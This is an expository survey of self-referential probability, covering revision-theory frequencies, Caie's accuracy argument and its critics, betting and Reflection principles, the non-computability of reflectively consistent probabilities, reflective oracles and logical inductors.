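The frequency of truth doesn't always converge. *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth* (Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb 2019) describes a sentence that changes its truth value only at stages 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. Each run is twice as long as everything before it, so the frequency of truth is at least 2/3 at the end of every true run and at most 1/3 at the end of every false one. Leitgeb used a generalised notion of limit that gives such sequences a value too. Using only finite stages can also give a plainly true sentence probability 0. If the starting list is empty, this happens to "however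 many times one adds 'is true' to 0=0, the result is true", which is false at every finite stage.

The 2019 construction therefore covers transfinite revisions. For every finite sample of stages, it computes how often a given sentence is true. An ultrafilter, the device that defines "most" in an ultrapower, determines which collections of samples count as enough. A sentence has probability r if, for any margin, its frequency is within that margin of r in enough samples. With a suitable ultrafilter, Probabilistic Convention T holds, and a sentence that settles into repeating the pattern true, true, false gets probability 2/3.

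The ultrafilter can also be chosen so that a sentence has probability 0 only if it is false at every stage, or so that the early stages are ignored, but not both. For example, "0=0 is not true" holds only at the starting stage, when the list is empty. It gets a positive infinitesimal probability under the first policy and 0 under the second. The paper defines one function with infinitesimal values and another with real values. The real-valued function is the standard part of the other, much as Fallenstein reads P as the standard part of Pr. The function with infinitesimals satisfies a strong law of infinite additivity, but the real-valued one is only finitely additive.

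Campbell-Moore and colleagues call these numbers semantic probabilities, since they come from the rules for "true". They don't regard the numbers as degrees of belief, but suggest that a person's degrees of belief might have to be weighted averages of them.

### Revising the probabilities themselves

In her thesis, Campbell-Moore also applies revision to the symbol Pr. One version sets Pr(⌜φ⌝) at each stage to the frequency with which φ was true at earlier stages. If the liar with threshold 0.3 starts with probability 0, it is true at the starting stage, false at the next three, and then true again because its frequency has fallen to 1/4. The frequency keeps rising and falling in this way and tends to 0.3, the value that outer reflection requires.

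The same calculation for H gives the value 1. H is true at the start, false at the next stage, when its frequency is 1, and true at every stage after that. After n ≥ 2 stages its frequency is 1 − 1/n, which is below 1 but tends to 1. At every later finite stage, "for some n, Pr(⌜H⌝) ≤ 1 − 1/n" holds, but for each particular n the inequality eventually fails. A limit stage that gives probability 1 to every sentence that is true from some stage on therefore violates the Gaifman condition as badly as the 2013 construction does. Leitgeb's 2012 construction has the same problem at stage ω, with McGee's sentence as the example.

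This approach keeps classical logic and ordinary probabilities, but it produces an endless sequence of interpretations, and Campbell-Moore admits that it is hard to single out any one of them as correct. The rule for limit stages is therefore important, and Campbell-Moore (2019) examines it separately in *Limits in the Revision Theory*.

### Comparison with the 2013 construction

| Approach | Classical logic | Additivity | Exact introspection | Standard models |
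|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer reflection (2013) | Yes | Countable over models, but the Gaifman condition fails | No, only to within any margin | They have total weight 0 |
| RKf | Yes | Finite | Inconsistent as an axiom | Yes |
| RKσ | Yes | Countable, with the Gaifman condition | Inconsistent as an axiom | No |
| Campbell-Moore's worlds | In the final models, but not among the sentences they call true | For ranges, with a matching Gaifman condition if the weights are countably additive | Yes, for sentences that are true | Yes |
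| Frequencies of truth | At every stage | Finite for real values, stronger with infinitesimals | The language has no Pr | At every stage |

The approaches differ most on a sentence like H. P assigns probability 1 to H and probability 0 to "Pr(⌜H⌝) = 1". RKf can't prove H, because rule 8 would then lead to a contradiction. In Campbell-Moore's worlds, H is undecided in the smallest fixed point, with a probability range from 0 to 1.

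For someone who wants a number for every sentence, outer reflection is the strongest option, because it constrains the probabilities of all the liars at once and keeps Pr within an infinitesimal of P. It requires giving up either the ordinary natural numbers or countable additivity. Campbell-Moore's models are better suited to reasoning about several people with opinions about each other, since each world can have its own weights and the ungrounded sentences cause no problems elsewhere. RKf is most useful for proving that a principle is impossible. It is a poor guide to whether the remaining principles are good, because a function can satisfy all its axioms while being certain and wrong about H.

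## What credence to have in a sentence about that credence

A reflectively consistent P gives a probabilistic liar with threshold 0.5 the probability 0.5, but the existence of such a P doesn't settle what a rational person should believe. A person's credence in a sentence is her degree of belief in it, usually a number from 0 to 1. Let B be the sentence "my credence in B is below 0.5". Michael Caie's 2013 paper "Rational Probabilistic Incoherence" argues that concern for accuracy favours credence 0.5 in B and 1 in not-B. These add up to 1.5, but the laws of probability require them to add up to 1.

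### Caie's accuracy argument

Accuracy is normally a reason to obey the laws of probability. The error of a credence can be measured as its squared distance from the truth value, which is 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one. Suppose someone has credence 0.5 in rain and 1 in no rain. Her total error is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 if it rains and 0.25 if it doesn't. With credences 0.25 and 0.75, her total error would be 1.125 if it rains and 0.125 if it doesn't, which is lower in both cases. James Joyce argued in 1998 that it is irrational to hold credences when some alternative is more accurate whatever the world is like.

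This reasoning fails if we replace rain with B. If her credence is 0.5 in B and 1 in not-B, B is false and her error is 0.25. If she switches to 0.25 in B and 0.75 in not-B, B becomes true and her error rises to 1.125. Caie concluded that she should score each pair of credences only in the world that would be actual if she had them.

Let x be her credence in B and y her credence in not-B.

| Credence in B | B is | Error | Coherent credences (y = 1 − x) | Best y |
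|---|---|---|---|---|
| x < 0.5 | True | (1 − x)² + y² | 2(1 − x)², always above 0.5 | y = 0 gives (1 − x)², always above 0.25 |
| x ≥ 0.5 | False | x² + (1 − y)² | 2x², lowest at x = 0.5, where it is 0.5 | y = 1 gives x², lowest at x = 0.5, where it is 0.25 |

As x approaches 0.5 from below, the errors approach those at 0.5 but stay above them. At x = 0.49 the coherent error is 0.5202 and the lowest incoherent error is 0.2601. At x = 0.499 they are about 0.502 and 0.251. So the best coherent credences are 0.5 in both B and not-B, with error 0.5, and the best overall are 0.5 in B and 1 in not-B, with error 0.25.

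Campbell-Moore, who sets out the argument in her thesis, averages the errors instead of adding them, which halves every figure but doesn't change which credences are best. The result also holds without squaring, for any measure that depends only on the distances between credences and truth values and falls when those distances shrink.

### What else the rule requires

Campbell-Moore answered Caie in a 2015 reply and expanded her answer in the thesis. She applies his rule to other sentences and finds that it leads to requirements much harder to accept than the one about B.

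| S is equivalent to | Most accurate credences under Caie's rule |
|---|---|
| "My credence in S is at most 0.5" | 0.5 in S |
| "My credence in S is between −0.25 and 0.5" | −0.25 in S, if credences may be negative |
| "My credence in S is below 0.5" | 0.5 in S and 0 in "S or 0=1" |
| "My credence in S is at most 0.5, or it is at most 0.6 and my credence in not-S is at least 0.2" | 0.6 in S and 0.2 in not-S for squared error; 0.5 and 0 for absolute error |

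In the top row, S is true at credence 0.5, so the person is only half confident of a true statement about her own credence. This weakens Caie's position, because one of his arguments against coherence was that it conflicts with knowing one's own credences. Under his rule, people who give up coherence still can't always know theirs.

The third row compares two logically equivalent sentences. Benja Fallenstein, who repaired part of the 2013 existence proof, pointed this case out to Campbell-Moore. In the bottom row, credences of 0.6 and 0.2 have a squared error of 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2, which is lower than the 0.25 for credences of 0.5 and 0. But their absolute error is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, which is higher than 0.5. Someone who follows Caie's rule therefore has to say which measure is right, whereas the usual argument for coherence works with many different measures.

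A defender of Caie could stipulate that credences are never negative and that equivalent sentences get equal credences. But then accuracy no longer justifies these requirements, and an opponent can stipulate coherence in the same way.

### Bets and calibration

The other traditional defence of the probability laws is the Dutch book argument, according to which a person who violates them will accept bets that together guarantee her a loss. With B, even a person who obeys them can't avoid a loss. Suppose she buys and sells tickets that pay £1 if B is true, at a price in pounds equal to her credence in B. If her credence is 0.5 or more, B is false, and she loses at least 50p by buying a ticket. If it is below 0.5, B is true, and she loses more than 50p by selling one.

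One could ask her to minimise her guaranteed losses, averaged over bets with £1 at stake. Campbell-Moore proves that this amounts to Caie's rule with absolute error. The bottom row of the table therefore shows that a person who minimises squared error may not minimise her losses. Campbell-Moore concludes that people shouldn't use their credences as betting prices when the credences affect whether they win. The same is true in other cases, such as when the size of a bet gives the bettor information about the outcome.

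Caie made a related argument in 2014 about calibration, which requires that 25% of the sentences to which a person gives credence 0.25 are true, and likewise for other credences. *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'* (Mahtani 2014) gives the example of someone who has credence 1/4 that each card in a pack is a diamond, and so is calibrated. If she considered only one card, her credence would have to be 0 or 1 for her to be calibrated, so Caie ignores how many sentences she happens to consider and asks what would happen if we added more of the same kind. Adding copies of B doesn't help, because if she gives them all credence x, they are all true when x is below 0.5 and all false otherwise, so the proportion of true ones is never x.

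### Accuracy with the credence held fixed

Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein, and separately Jennifer Carr, distinguish the accuracy of a credence from the accuracy of the *act* of adopting it. Konek and Levinstein argue that beliefs are good because they fit the world, not because they change the world to fit them. On this view, Caie's rule is wrong to assess the accuracy of the act. We should instead hold fixed a person's present credences and whatever they make true, and ask which credences look most accurate from that standpoint.

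Suppose that her present credences are 1/3 in B and 2/3 in not-B, so B is true. Campbell-Moore compares three questions:

| Question | Best credences in B and not-B |
|---|---|
| Which would have the least error if she adopted them? | 1/2 and 1 |
| Which have the least expected error, weighting each outcome by her present credences? | 1/3 and 2/3 |
| Which have the least error, given that B is in fact true? | 1 and 0 |

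The middle question favours any coherent credences a person already has, so it gives the usual argument for coherence and adds nothing about B in particular. Campbell-Moore thinks this makes the question too lenient. Her example is Sophie, who is certain that a coin landed tails but also certain that her credence in heads is 1. Sophie's credences are coherent, so they are the best available by her own weighting, although she is completely wrong about her credence in heads.

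Campbell-Moore therefore prefers the last question for a person who knows her own credences. This reply removes the pressure towards incoherence, but it leaves the person without any precise credence in B that she can both hold and approve of. If she moves to credence 1, B is false and the most accurate credence is 0. If she then moves to 0, B is true and the most accurate credence is 1. The revision theory of truth produces the same flipping for the liar sentence.

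The trouble comes from the jump at 0.5. In a version of Hilary Greaves's promotion example, the chance that the boss promotes Alice is 1 minus her credence that he will. The chance falls smoothly as her credence rises, so the two must be equal somewhere. They are equal at 0.5, which is then her best credence whether or not we hold the chance fixed. B's truth value instead jumps from 1 to 0 and never equals her credence.

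### Credences without a single value

Perhaps a rational person has no precise credence in B. *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (Bowen 2021) argues that she should suspend judgment about it. Philosophers discuss this attitude more often for all-or-nothing belief than for degrees of belief.

Campbell-Moore shows how to fit indefinite credences into the argument from accuracy. Suppose a set of credences represents the person's state of belief, and the set for B contains just 0 and 1. If we hold the credence fixed at 0, B is true and the best credence is 1, and if we hold it fixed at 1, the best credence is 0. The set therefore stays the same, even though neither member is stable alone. In her similar version with ranges, B has no truth value, and we score it once as if its value were 0 and once as if it were 1. The best lower and upper limits are then 0 and 1, which is the range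 the person already has.

Campbell-Moore presents the result for sets of credences as an idea that still needs working out. Researchers have found that no measure giving a set of credences a single score has the property the usual accuracy argument needs. She therefore lets the score itself be a set, but then it is unclear what minimising the score means.

The reply also faces a revenge problem. Let D be equivalent to "it is not the case that every credence in my set for D is at least 0.5". If her set for D is {0, 1}, D is true. If she knows her set, she can work this out and should be certain of D. Her set is then {1}, which makes D false. One can avoid this problem by denying that she knows exactly what her set is, but one could already have avoided the original problem by denying that she knows her exact credence.

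### Credences that one doesn't know exactly

A coherent person can't have a precise credence in B and also know exactly what it is, for the same reason that exact reflection is impossible. So we have to give up one of these assumptions, and it is plausible that rational people needn't know their credences exactly, since nobody can tell whether her credence in rain is 0.6 or 0.6001.

Outer reflection permits this uncertainty, because P can assign probability 1 to its value for B being within any positive margin of 0.5 while leaving open whether that value is below 0.5. Campbell-Moore describes the 2013 result as a proof that the laws of probability are consistent with approximate introspection. A real person might know only that her credence is between 0.45 and 0.55, and think it as likely as not to be below 0.5.

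This reply answers Caie's accuracy argument when combined with expected error, the middle question in the table above, but not by itself. If her credence is exactly 0.5, B is false, and her actual error is still 0.5, compared with 0.25 for Caie's credences. But since she isn't sure whether B is true, the pair of credences 0.5 and 0.5 has an expected error of 0.5, and every other pair has a higher one. Caie's pair has an expected error of 0.5 × 1.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.75.

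Outer reflection also rules out Sophie's credences. If her credence in heads is 0, she must be certain that it is below 0.01, so she can't also be certain that it is 1. Outer reflection therefore requires self-knowledge that minimising expected error does not. But accuracy doesn't justify outer reflection here, so its defenders need another argument for it. The remaining dispute with Caie is whether a person should minimise the error she expects or the error she would actually have.

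### Trusting one's future credences

Van Fraassen's principle that a rational person defers to her future self is also called Reflection. With $Cr_0$ for her credence today and $Cr_1$ for her credence tomorrow, it is

$$Cr_0(A \mid Cr_1(A) = r) = r.$$

Outer reflection instead requires a person's opinions about her *present* credences to be nearly right. Neither principle implies the other. The person who expects to take the flying drug may know her present credences perfectly and still distrust the credences she will have tomorrow, and Sophie may completely trust tomorrow's credences while being wrong about today's.

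Many philosophers state the principle in terms of averages, with today's credence equal to the average of tomorrow's possible credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. The formula implies this version, which is weaker when applied to a single sentence. Let B′ be "tomorrow my credence in B′ will be below 0.5", and suppose she thinks tomorrow's credence is equally likely to be 0 or 1. B′ is true if that credence is 0 and false if it is 1, so her credence today is 0.5, which matches the average. But given that tomorrow's credence will be 0, B′ is certain, while the formula requires her credence in it to be 0.

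Van Fraassen defended his principle with a Dutch book argument. Suppose there is a 50% chance that she will take the drug, and that it will give her credence 0.99 that she can fly. Today her credence that she can fly, given that she takes it, is 0.01. A bookie can then make three trades with her:

- Today he pays 1 cent for a ticket that pays $1 if she takes the drug and can fly. She refunds the cent if she doesn't take it.
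- Today he also makes an even bet of 49 cents with her that she won't take the drug.
- If she takes it, tomorrow he sells her a ticket that pays $1 if she can fly, for 99 cents.

He gains 49 cents whether or not she takes the drug. If she takes it, he gains 98 cents on the tickets and loses 49 on the bet. If she doesn't, he wins 49 cents on the bet.

Briggs argues in *Distorted Reflection* (2009) that this loss is a sign of justified self-doubt, not incoherence. Similarly, someone eating spaghetti may know that she will forget it by tomorrow. Her credence that she ate it will then be only 0.1, because she has spaghetti for dinner 10% of the time, but that is no reason to doubt it now. Briggs derives a qualified principle that applies only to people who are certain that they will update correctly on true evidence. The derivation assumes that they know their present credences exactly, but a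 coherent person can't know her exact credence in B.

Zollman and Dorst (2025) examine how far the betting argument depends on self-knowledge in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*. In their example, a woman has credence 0.5 that a coin will land heads. She will become certain of heads if it lands heads, but will stay at 0.5 if it lands tails. Her average future credence in heads is therefore 0.75, which violates Reflection.

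Suppose she posts her credences as prices for $1 tickets. Today a bookie buys half a ticket on heads for 25 cents, so he gains 25 cents if the coin lands heads and loses 25 cents if it lands tails. If her price tomorrow is still 50 cents, he sells her a full ticket, which is worthless because the coin landed tails. The 50 cents she pays more than covers his loss, so he makes 25 cents either way.

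Whether she can escape depends on why she stays at 0.5 after tails. If she knew then that her credence was 0.5, she could infer that the coin had landed tails. There are two ways she might fail to infer this:

- **She doesn't know her credence.** After tails, she thinks it equally likely that she is certain of heads. But if she sees that she has posted a price of 50 cents, she can work out that the coin landed tails and correct herself. If she doesn't, the bookie profits.
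- **She knows her credence but changes her mind about what is possible.** After tails, she gives credence 0.5 to the possibility that the coin landed heads and left her unsure, which she ruled out the day before. The bookie can profit from this too.

The two cases differ if the bookie has to fix all his offers in advance. Suppose he offers a ticket on heads for 50 cents tomorrow. The woman who doesn't know her credence buys it after either result, so he is making a fair bet with no sure profit. But he can offer the woman who changes her mind a ticket on "heads, and I am unsure" for 50 cents. She buys it only after tails, when it is worthless, so with today's half-ticket he makes 25 cents whether the coin lands heads or tails.

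Zollman and Dorst conclude that the dispute depends on whether people who don't know their credences reliably act on them. If they do, their actions reveal their credences, and they can correct any violation of Reflection. If they don't, the violations can last and may be rational. In one model from cognitive science, for example, people act on a few random samples from their probabilities, so a single action reveals little about those probabilities. Zollman and Dorst don't know how best to define coherence for such people.

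B is a harder case than the coin, because there is no correct credence for her to move to. If she posts a price of 50 cents for a ticket on B, and the price reveals her exact credence, she can infer that B is false and lower the price to 0, which makes B true. But if she rounds her prices to the nearest cent, a price of 50 cents doesn't reveal whether her credence is just below 0.5, and a bookie who sees only the price can't be sure of a profit.

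## Computable approximations: reflective oracles and logical inductors

The 2013 theorem guarantees that a reflectively consistent P exists, but a program that used P would have to compute its probabilities. No algorithm can compute them, for a reason that has little to do with reflection.

### Why no algorithm computes P

Let f be a computable function that assigns a rational number to every sentence. Then f can't give every theorem of Robinson arithmetic (Q) more than 1/2 and every sentence that Q refutes less than 1/2. Q can represent f, so the diagonal lemma provides a sentence D such that Q proves

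$$D \leftrightarrow f(\ulcorner D\urcorner) \le \tfrac12.$$

- **If f(D) ≤ 1/2**, Q proves this, because it is the result of a finite calculation. So Q proves D, and f gives a theorem at most 1/2.
- **If f(D) > 1/2**, Q proves that too, and so refutes D. Then f gives a refutable sentence more than 1/2.

D is a probabilistic liar sentence with f in place of Pr. P can be reflectively consistent despite its own liar sentences because T leaves the exact value of Pr open, whereas Q settles the exact value of f.

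The argument requires rational values. With real values we can meet the condition, where an algorithm computes a real number if it can produce a fraction within any requested margin of it. We search for a proof or a refutation of φ in Q. If we find a proof at step n, let f(φ) = 1/2 + 2⁻ⁿ, and if we find a refutation at step n, let f(φ) = 1/2 − 2⁻ⁿ. If the search never ends, let f(φ) = 1/2. To compute f(φ) to within 2⁻ᵏ, we run the search for k steps and answer 1/2 if it has found nothing. So f is computable, and it gives theorems values above 1/2 and refutable sentences values below 1/2. But no algorithm can always determine from the approximations whether a value is above, below or equal to 1/2.

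P leaves a much wider gap, since it gives theorems probability 1 and refutable sentences probability 0. An algorithm that approximated P to within 1/4 would give every theorem at least 3/4 and every refutable sentence at most 1/4, which we have just ruled out. Lower bounds alone are no easier to compute. An algorithm that produced lower bounds converging to P(φ) for every sentence φ would also give converging upper bounds, because P(φ) = 1 − P(¬φ), and so it would compute P.

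### Whether arithmetic can define P

A function that no algorithm computes may still be definable in arithmetic, like the function that returns 1 for theorems of PA and 0 for other sentences. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, study this distinction for inductive logic, which assigns probabilities to sentences to model scientific reasoning. Hilary Putnam wanted such a logic to have a language rich enough for science and probabilities that a learning machine could use. They show that these two aims conflict.

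In 1982, Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published a framework whose language is that of arithmetic plus some symbols for empirical facts. All its models have the ordinary natural numbers, and a sentence that holds in all of them gets probability 1. Every true sentence of arithmetic therefore has probability 1, and every false one has probability 0. If an arithmetical formula defined these probabilities, or rational approximations to them, then "φ's probability is within 2⁻ⁿ of 1 for every n" would define truth in ℕ, which contradicts Tarski's theorem.

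Allowing nonstandard models doesn't help if we keep the Gaifman condition. If PA is consistent, PA refutes every instance of the sentence "some number codes a PA-proof of 0=1". Every finite disjunction of instances then has probability 0, so the sentence has probability 0 by the Gaifman condition. So "PA is consistent" gets probability 1, although PA doesn't prove it. Mercier and colleagues extend this argument step by step to sentences with more quantifiers. They conclude that any coherent distribution that gives PA's theorems probability 1 and satisfies the Gaifman condition agrees with truth in ℕ on every arithmetical sentence.

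Gaifman and Snir knew of the problem and proposed calling a probability function definable if arithmetic defines its values on the simplest empirical sentences, which have no quantifiers and determine all the other values. Mercier and colleagues object that those sentences contain almost no arithmetic, so the proposal gives up the rich language.

The undefinability result does not apply to the 2013 distribution, which violates the Gaifman condition because of the sentence H and is only required to give probability 1 to what T proves. When Mercier and colleagues require probability 1 only for provable sentences, they find functions that are *limit-computable*, meaning that an algorithm produces an endless series of guesses for each sentence that converges to its probability. One such function is built by going through all the sentences in order and adding each one to the theory unless the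 theory so far refutes it. The function gives probability 1 to the sentences of the resulting complete theory. Another is a weighted average of finitely many functions of this kind. Neither satisfies outer reflection, because a reflectively consistent P gives every complete theory probability 0.

However, if an algorithm can list T's axioms, some reflectively consistent distribution is limit-computable too, and so has a definition in arithmetic. The reason is that every failure shows up at finite precision. If a candidate is incoherent, gives a theorem of T less than 1, or violates outer reflection, then good enough approximations to finitely many of its values prove it. All candidates close enough to it fail for the same reason. We can use this to search:

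1. For each k, divide the possible values of the first k sentences into finitely many boxes with sides of length 2⁻ᵏ.
2. If a box contains no reflectively consistent distribution, then by compactness finitely many of these failures cover the whole box, and a search eventually finds them.
3. At each stage, choose the first box for k = 1 that the search has not ruled out, then the first such box for k = 2 inside it, and so on. Count a box as ruled out once all the smaller boxes in it are.

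The search never returns to a box it has rejected, so each choice changes only finitely often. The final boxes converge to a single distribution. This distribution is reflectively consistent because it is a limit of reflectively consistent distributions, and limits preserve all the conditions.

Most reflectively consistent distributions have no such definition, because there are uncountably many of them and only countably many formulas. If T contains every arithmetical truth, Tarski's theorem implies that none of them has one.

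Mercier and colleagues don't think limit-computable probabilities are of any practical use. We can never tell from the algorithm how close its current guess is, or whether the guess is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on methods that are accurate only in the limit, but they usually know how fast the errors shrink.

### Oracles that describe programs

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, considered programs instead of sentences. Their programs are Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, that can also flip a coin with any rational bias and query an oracle O, a device outside the machine. A query consists of a machine M and a rational number p, and O returns 1 or 0. M may itself query O.

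O is a *reflective oracle* if the following holds for every p and every M that is certain to halt and return 0 or 1:

- If M returns 1 with probability above p, then O(M, p) = 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability below p, then O(M, p) = 0.
- If M returns 1 with probability exactly p, O may return either number, and may choose at random.

Random choices are independent, even when a machine repeats the same query. An answer of 1 means that the probability is at least p, and an answer of 0 means that it is at most p.

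Now let M be a machine that queries O(M, 1/2) and returns the opposite of the answer. (M can refer to itself because a program can contain instructions for building its own code, as the liar sentence does.) Let r be the probability that O returns 1. Then M returns 1 with probability 1 − r.

- **If 1 − r > 1/2**, O must return 1, so r = 1 and M never returns 1.
- **If 1 − r < 1/2**, O must return 0, so r = 0 and M always returns 1.
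- **If 1 − r = 1/2**, O may choose at random, and r = 1/2 is consistent.

So O answers this query with a fair coin toss. If M uses the threshold 0.3 instead, it returns 1 with probability 0.3, and r = 0.7. O gives a definite answer at every other threshold, such as O(M, 0.29) = 1 and O(M, 0.31) = 0. The liar G with p = 0.3 behaves the same way under outer reflection, except that the uncertainty comes from infinitesimal differences between models.

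Machines that make several queries lead to other equations for r. For example, a machine that queries O about itself twice at 1/2, and returns 1 exactly when both answers are 0, returns 1 with probability (1 − r)². This must equal 1/2, so r = 1 − √½ ≈ 0.29.

The counterpart of H is a machine M₁ that returns the opposite of O(M₁, 1). If M₁ returned 1 with probability below 1, O would return 0 and M₁ would always return 1, a contradiction. So M₁ always returns 1 and O(M₁, 1) = 0. This answer is correct because it means only that the probability of M₁ returning 1 is at most 1. P, by contrast, is certain of H, which is false of P. A program that queries O(M₁, 1 − 1/n) for n = 1, 2, 3, …, looking for an answer of 0, correctly never finds one, because M₁ always returns 1. Reflective oracles need no nonstandard numbers, but they cannot directly answer questions about all numbers at once.

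### Why a reflective oracle exists

One oracle has to give suitable answers about all machines, and these machines may query it about each other. The proof assigns two unknowns, the probability that O returns 1 to each query and the probability e(M) that each machine M returns 1. It connects them one step of computation at a time, treating a machine that has already taken a step as a new machine:

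| First step of M | Condition on e(M) |
|---|---|
| An ordinary step that leads to N | e(M) = e(N) |
| A coin flip that leads to N with probability c and otherwise to N′ | e(M) = c·e(N) + (1 − c)·e(N′) |
| A query that O answers with 1 with probability r, leading to N after 1 and N′ after 0 | e(M) = r·e(N) + (1 − r)·e(N′) |
| Halting | e(M) is the number returned |

Given values for e, the probability that O(M, p) = 1 must be 1 if e(M) > p and 0 if e(M) < p, and can be anything from 0 to 1 if e(M) = p. This is the same vertical jump as in the picture for the liar sentence, and the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem again gives a fixed point.

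For a machine stuck in a loop, the table only requires e(M) to equal itself, so e(M) can be anything. The proof therefore covers machines that may never halt, with a slightly different guarantee. O returns 1 if M returns 1 with probability above p, and 0 if M returns 0 with probability above 1 − p. Otherwise, O may treat a failure to halt as either result.

No algorithm can compute this stronger kind of oracle. For each sentence φ, there is a machine that searches for a proof or a refutation of φ in Q and returns 1 if it finds a proof and 0 if it finds a refutation. When queried about this machine at threshold 1/2, O must return 1 if φ is a theorem and 0 if Q refutes it. An algorithm that approximated O's probabilities to within 1/4 would therefore separate theorems from refutable sentences, which no algorithm can do. The search through boxes does produce a limit-computable oracle, though,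 because any failure of the conditions above can also be detected at finite precision.

### Oracles and games

Fallenstein and colleagues wanted a foundation for game theory in which a player is an ordinary program in the environment. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Two deterministic programs can't both predict each other here, since the loser would have done better to switch. If each simulates the other, neither finishes.

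With a reflective oracle, each program can make its choice with a single query. Each player has a machine that returns 1 with probability (h − t + 1)/2, where h and t are the player's expected winnings from heads and from tails. The player queries O about this machine at threshold 1/2 and plays heads if the answer is 1. Let the first player choose heads with probability x and the second with probability y. The first player's machine then returns 1 with probability y, and the second player's with probability 1 − x. So the first player must play heads if y > 1/2 and tails if y < 1/2, while the second must play tails if x > 1/2 and heads if x < 1/2. Both players can meet these conditions only if x = y = 1/2.

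This game corresponds to the pair of sentences A, equivalent to "Pr(⌜B⌝) < 1/2", and B, equivalent to "Pr(⌜A⌝) > 1/2". Outer reflection leaves the probability of A ∧ B open, but the oracle's answers are independent, so the probability that both players choose heads is 1/4. If both players instead win when their choices match, there are three solutions, x = y = 0, 1/2 or 1, as for the truth-teller.

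Programs that choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy, and every Nash equilibrium of the game corresponds to some reflective oracle. Conversely, Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game for any finite set of queries whose machines query O only about members of the set, and only a limited number of times. The game's equilibria give suitable probabilities for all of these queries. Any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria can therefore find the oracle's answers for such a set, although no algorithm can do so for all queries.

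### Prices that improve every day

The other approach is to compute probabilities that are wrong at first and get better. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence P₁, P₂, P₃, … of functions from sentences to rational numbers between 0 and 1. *Logical Induction* treats Pₙ(φ) as the price on day n of a share in φ, which is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. A separate process lists the theorems of a theory such as PA, a few more each day.

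A trader is an algorithm that computes its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. Its orders must depend continuously on the prices up to and including that day's. A trader *exploits* the market if it has unbounded possible gains but bounded possible losses, where "possible" means compatible with the theorems listed so far. The market is a logical inductor if no trader exploits it.

An algorithm can construct a logical inductor by combining more and more traders into one, giving each less weight than those before. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that each day there are prices at which the combined trader cannot profit. The algorithm searches for rational prices close enough to these that the combined trader can gain at most $2⁻ⁿ on day n, whatever turns out to be true. Its total gain therefore stays below $1.

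Each Pₙ is computable and has rational values, so by the argument about D it gives some theorem at most 1/2 or some refutable sentence at least 1/2. But for any fixed sentence, its probability under Pₙ converges as n grows. The limits form a coherent distribution P∞ that gives every theorem probability 1. P∞ is thus limit-computable but not computable, and no algorithm can bound the remaining error for every sentence. P∞ also violates the Gaifman condition, as a definable distribution must. If a program runs forever but PA can't prove this, P∞ gives a positive probability to the claim that it halts.

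### Knowing today's prices

Because the prices are computable, arithmetic can already express statements such as "Pₙ(φ) > 0.7", and the language needs no extra symbol Pr. The self-knowledge theorem concerns a sequence φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that an algorithm can write down in polynomial time, with one sentence for each day. It allows for two errors. Choose margins δₙ that shrink to 0 and intervals (aₙ, bₙ), which may depend on the prices. Then there are errors εₙ that also shrink to 0, such that on every day n:

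- If Pₙ(φₙ) lies inside the interval by more than δₙ, the price of "aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ" is above 1 − εₙ.
- If Pₙ(φₙ) lies outside the interval by at least δₙ, the price of that sentence is below εₙ.

Without the two errors, this would be outer reflection. To see why it holds, suppose the first condition applied on infinitely many days, but the sentence cost less than 90 cents each time. A trader can check on day n that the sentence is true, buy a share, wait until the listed theorems confirm the sentence, collect $1, and repeat this without limit. The margin δₙ is necessary because the trader's orders must be continuous, so it can't start buying abruptly at the edge of the interval.

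It is also a theorem that the difference between Pₙ(φₙ) and the market's expected value for the quantity "Pₙ(φₙ)" tends to 0 as n grows. This is an approximate form of the averaging principle that Christiano proposed for models.

These theorems guarantee that the errors shrink over a long sequence, but they give no useful bound on how fast and don't limit the error on any particular day. *Logical Induction* calls the algorithm theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical.

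### The price of "my price today is below 0.5"

For each day n, let χₙ be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "Pₙ(χₙ) < 0.5". If a share in χₙ costs 40 cents on day n, χₙ is true and a buyer gains 60 cents. If it costs 60 cents, χₙ is false and a seller gains 60 cents. A trader that bought one share below 50 cents and sold one at 50 cents or above would profit at any price. The continuity rule forbids this strategy because its order jumps from buying to selling at 50 cents.

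Suppose instead that at price x a trader buys 10(0.5 − x) shares, where a negative number means selling. It buys one share at 40 cents and none at 50, so with this trader alone the price is 50 cents. χₙ is then false on every day. A second trader might notice this and sell 0.01 shares each day regardless of the price. The orders now cancel when 10(0.5 − x) = 0.01, at a price of 49.9 cents, which makes χₙ true:

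| Second trader | Price of χₙ on day n | χₙ is | Second trader's result per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 50 cents | False | – |
| Sells 0.01 shares | 49.9 cents | True | Loses 50.1 cents |
| Buys 0.01 shares | 50.1 cents | False | Loses 50.1 cents |

A steady bet in either direction moves the price just far enough to make the bet wrong. More generally, the paradox-resistance theorem shows that for any rational p strictly between 0 and 1, if χₙ is equivalent to "Pₙ(χₙ) < p", then Pₙ(χₙ) tends to p.

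The price doesn't settle on one side of p in a way that a trader could predict. For p = 0.8, the proportion of true sentences among χ₁, …, χₙ comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often as n grows. Outer reflection gives the corresponding liar sentence probability 0.8 by making it true in a set of models with probability 0.8. With a logical inductor, the split is between days instead of models, and each day's price either equals 0.8 or differs from it by an ordinary rational number.

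Each χₙ also has a definite truth value, which anyone can find by calculating Pₙ(χₙ). The price of χₙ is close to p on day n, but moves towards 0 or 1 once the list of theorems includes the result of this calculation.

### Trusting later prices

Let f(n) be a day later than n, chosen by a suitable computable rule. As n grows, the difference between a logical inductor's price Pₙ(φₙ) and the price it expects, on day n, that φₙ will have on day f(n) tends to 0. So, in the limit, a logical inductor doesn't predict that its prices will rise or fall on average. This is the averaged version of van Fraassen's Reflection, but for changes that come from further calculation instead of new observations.

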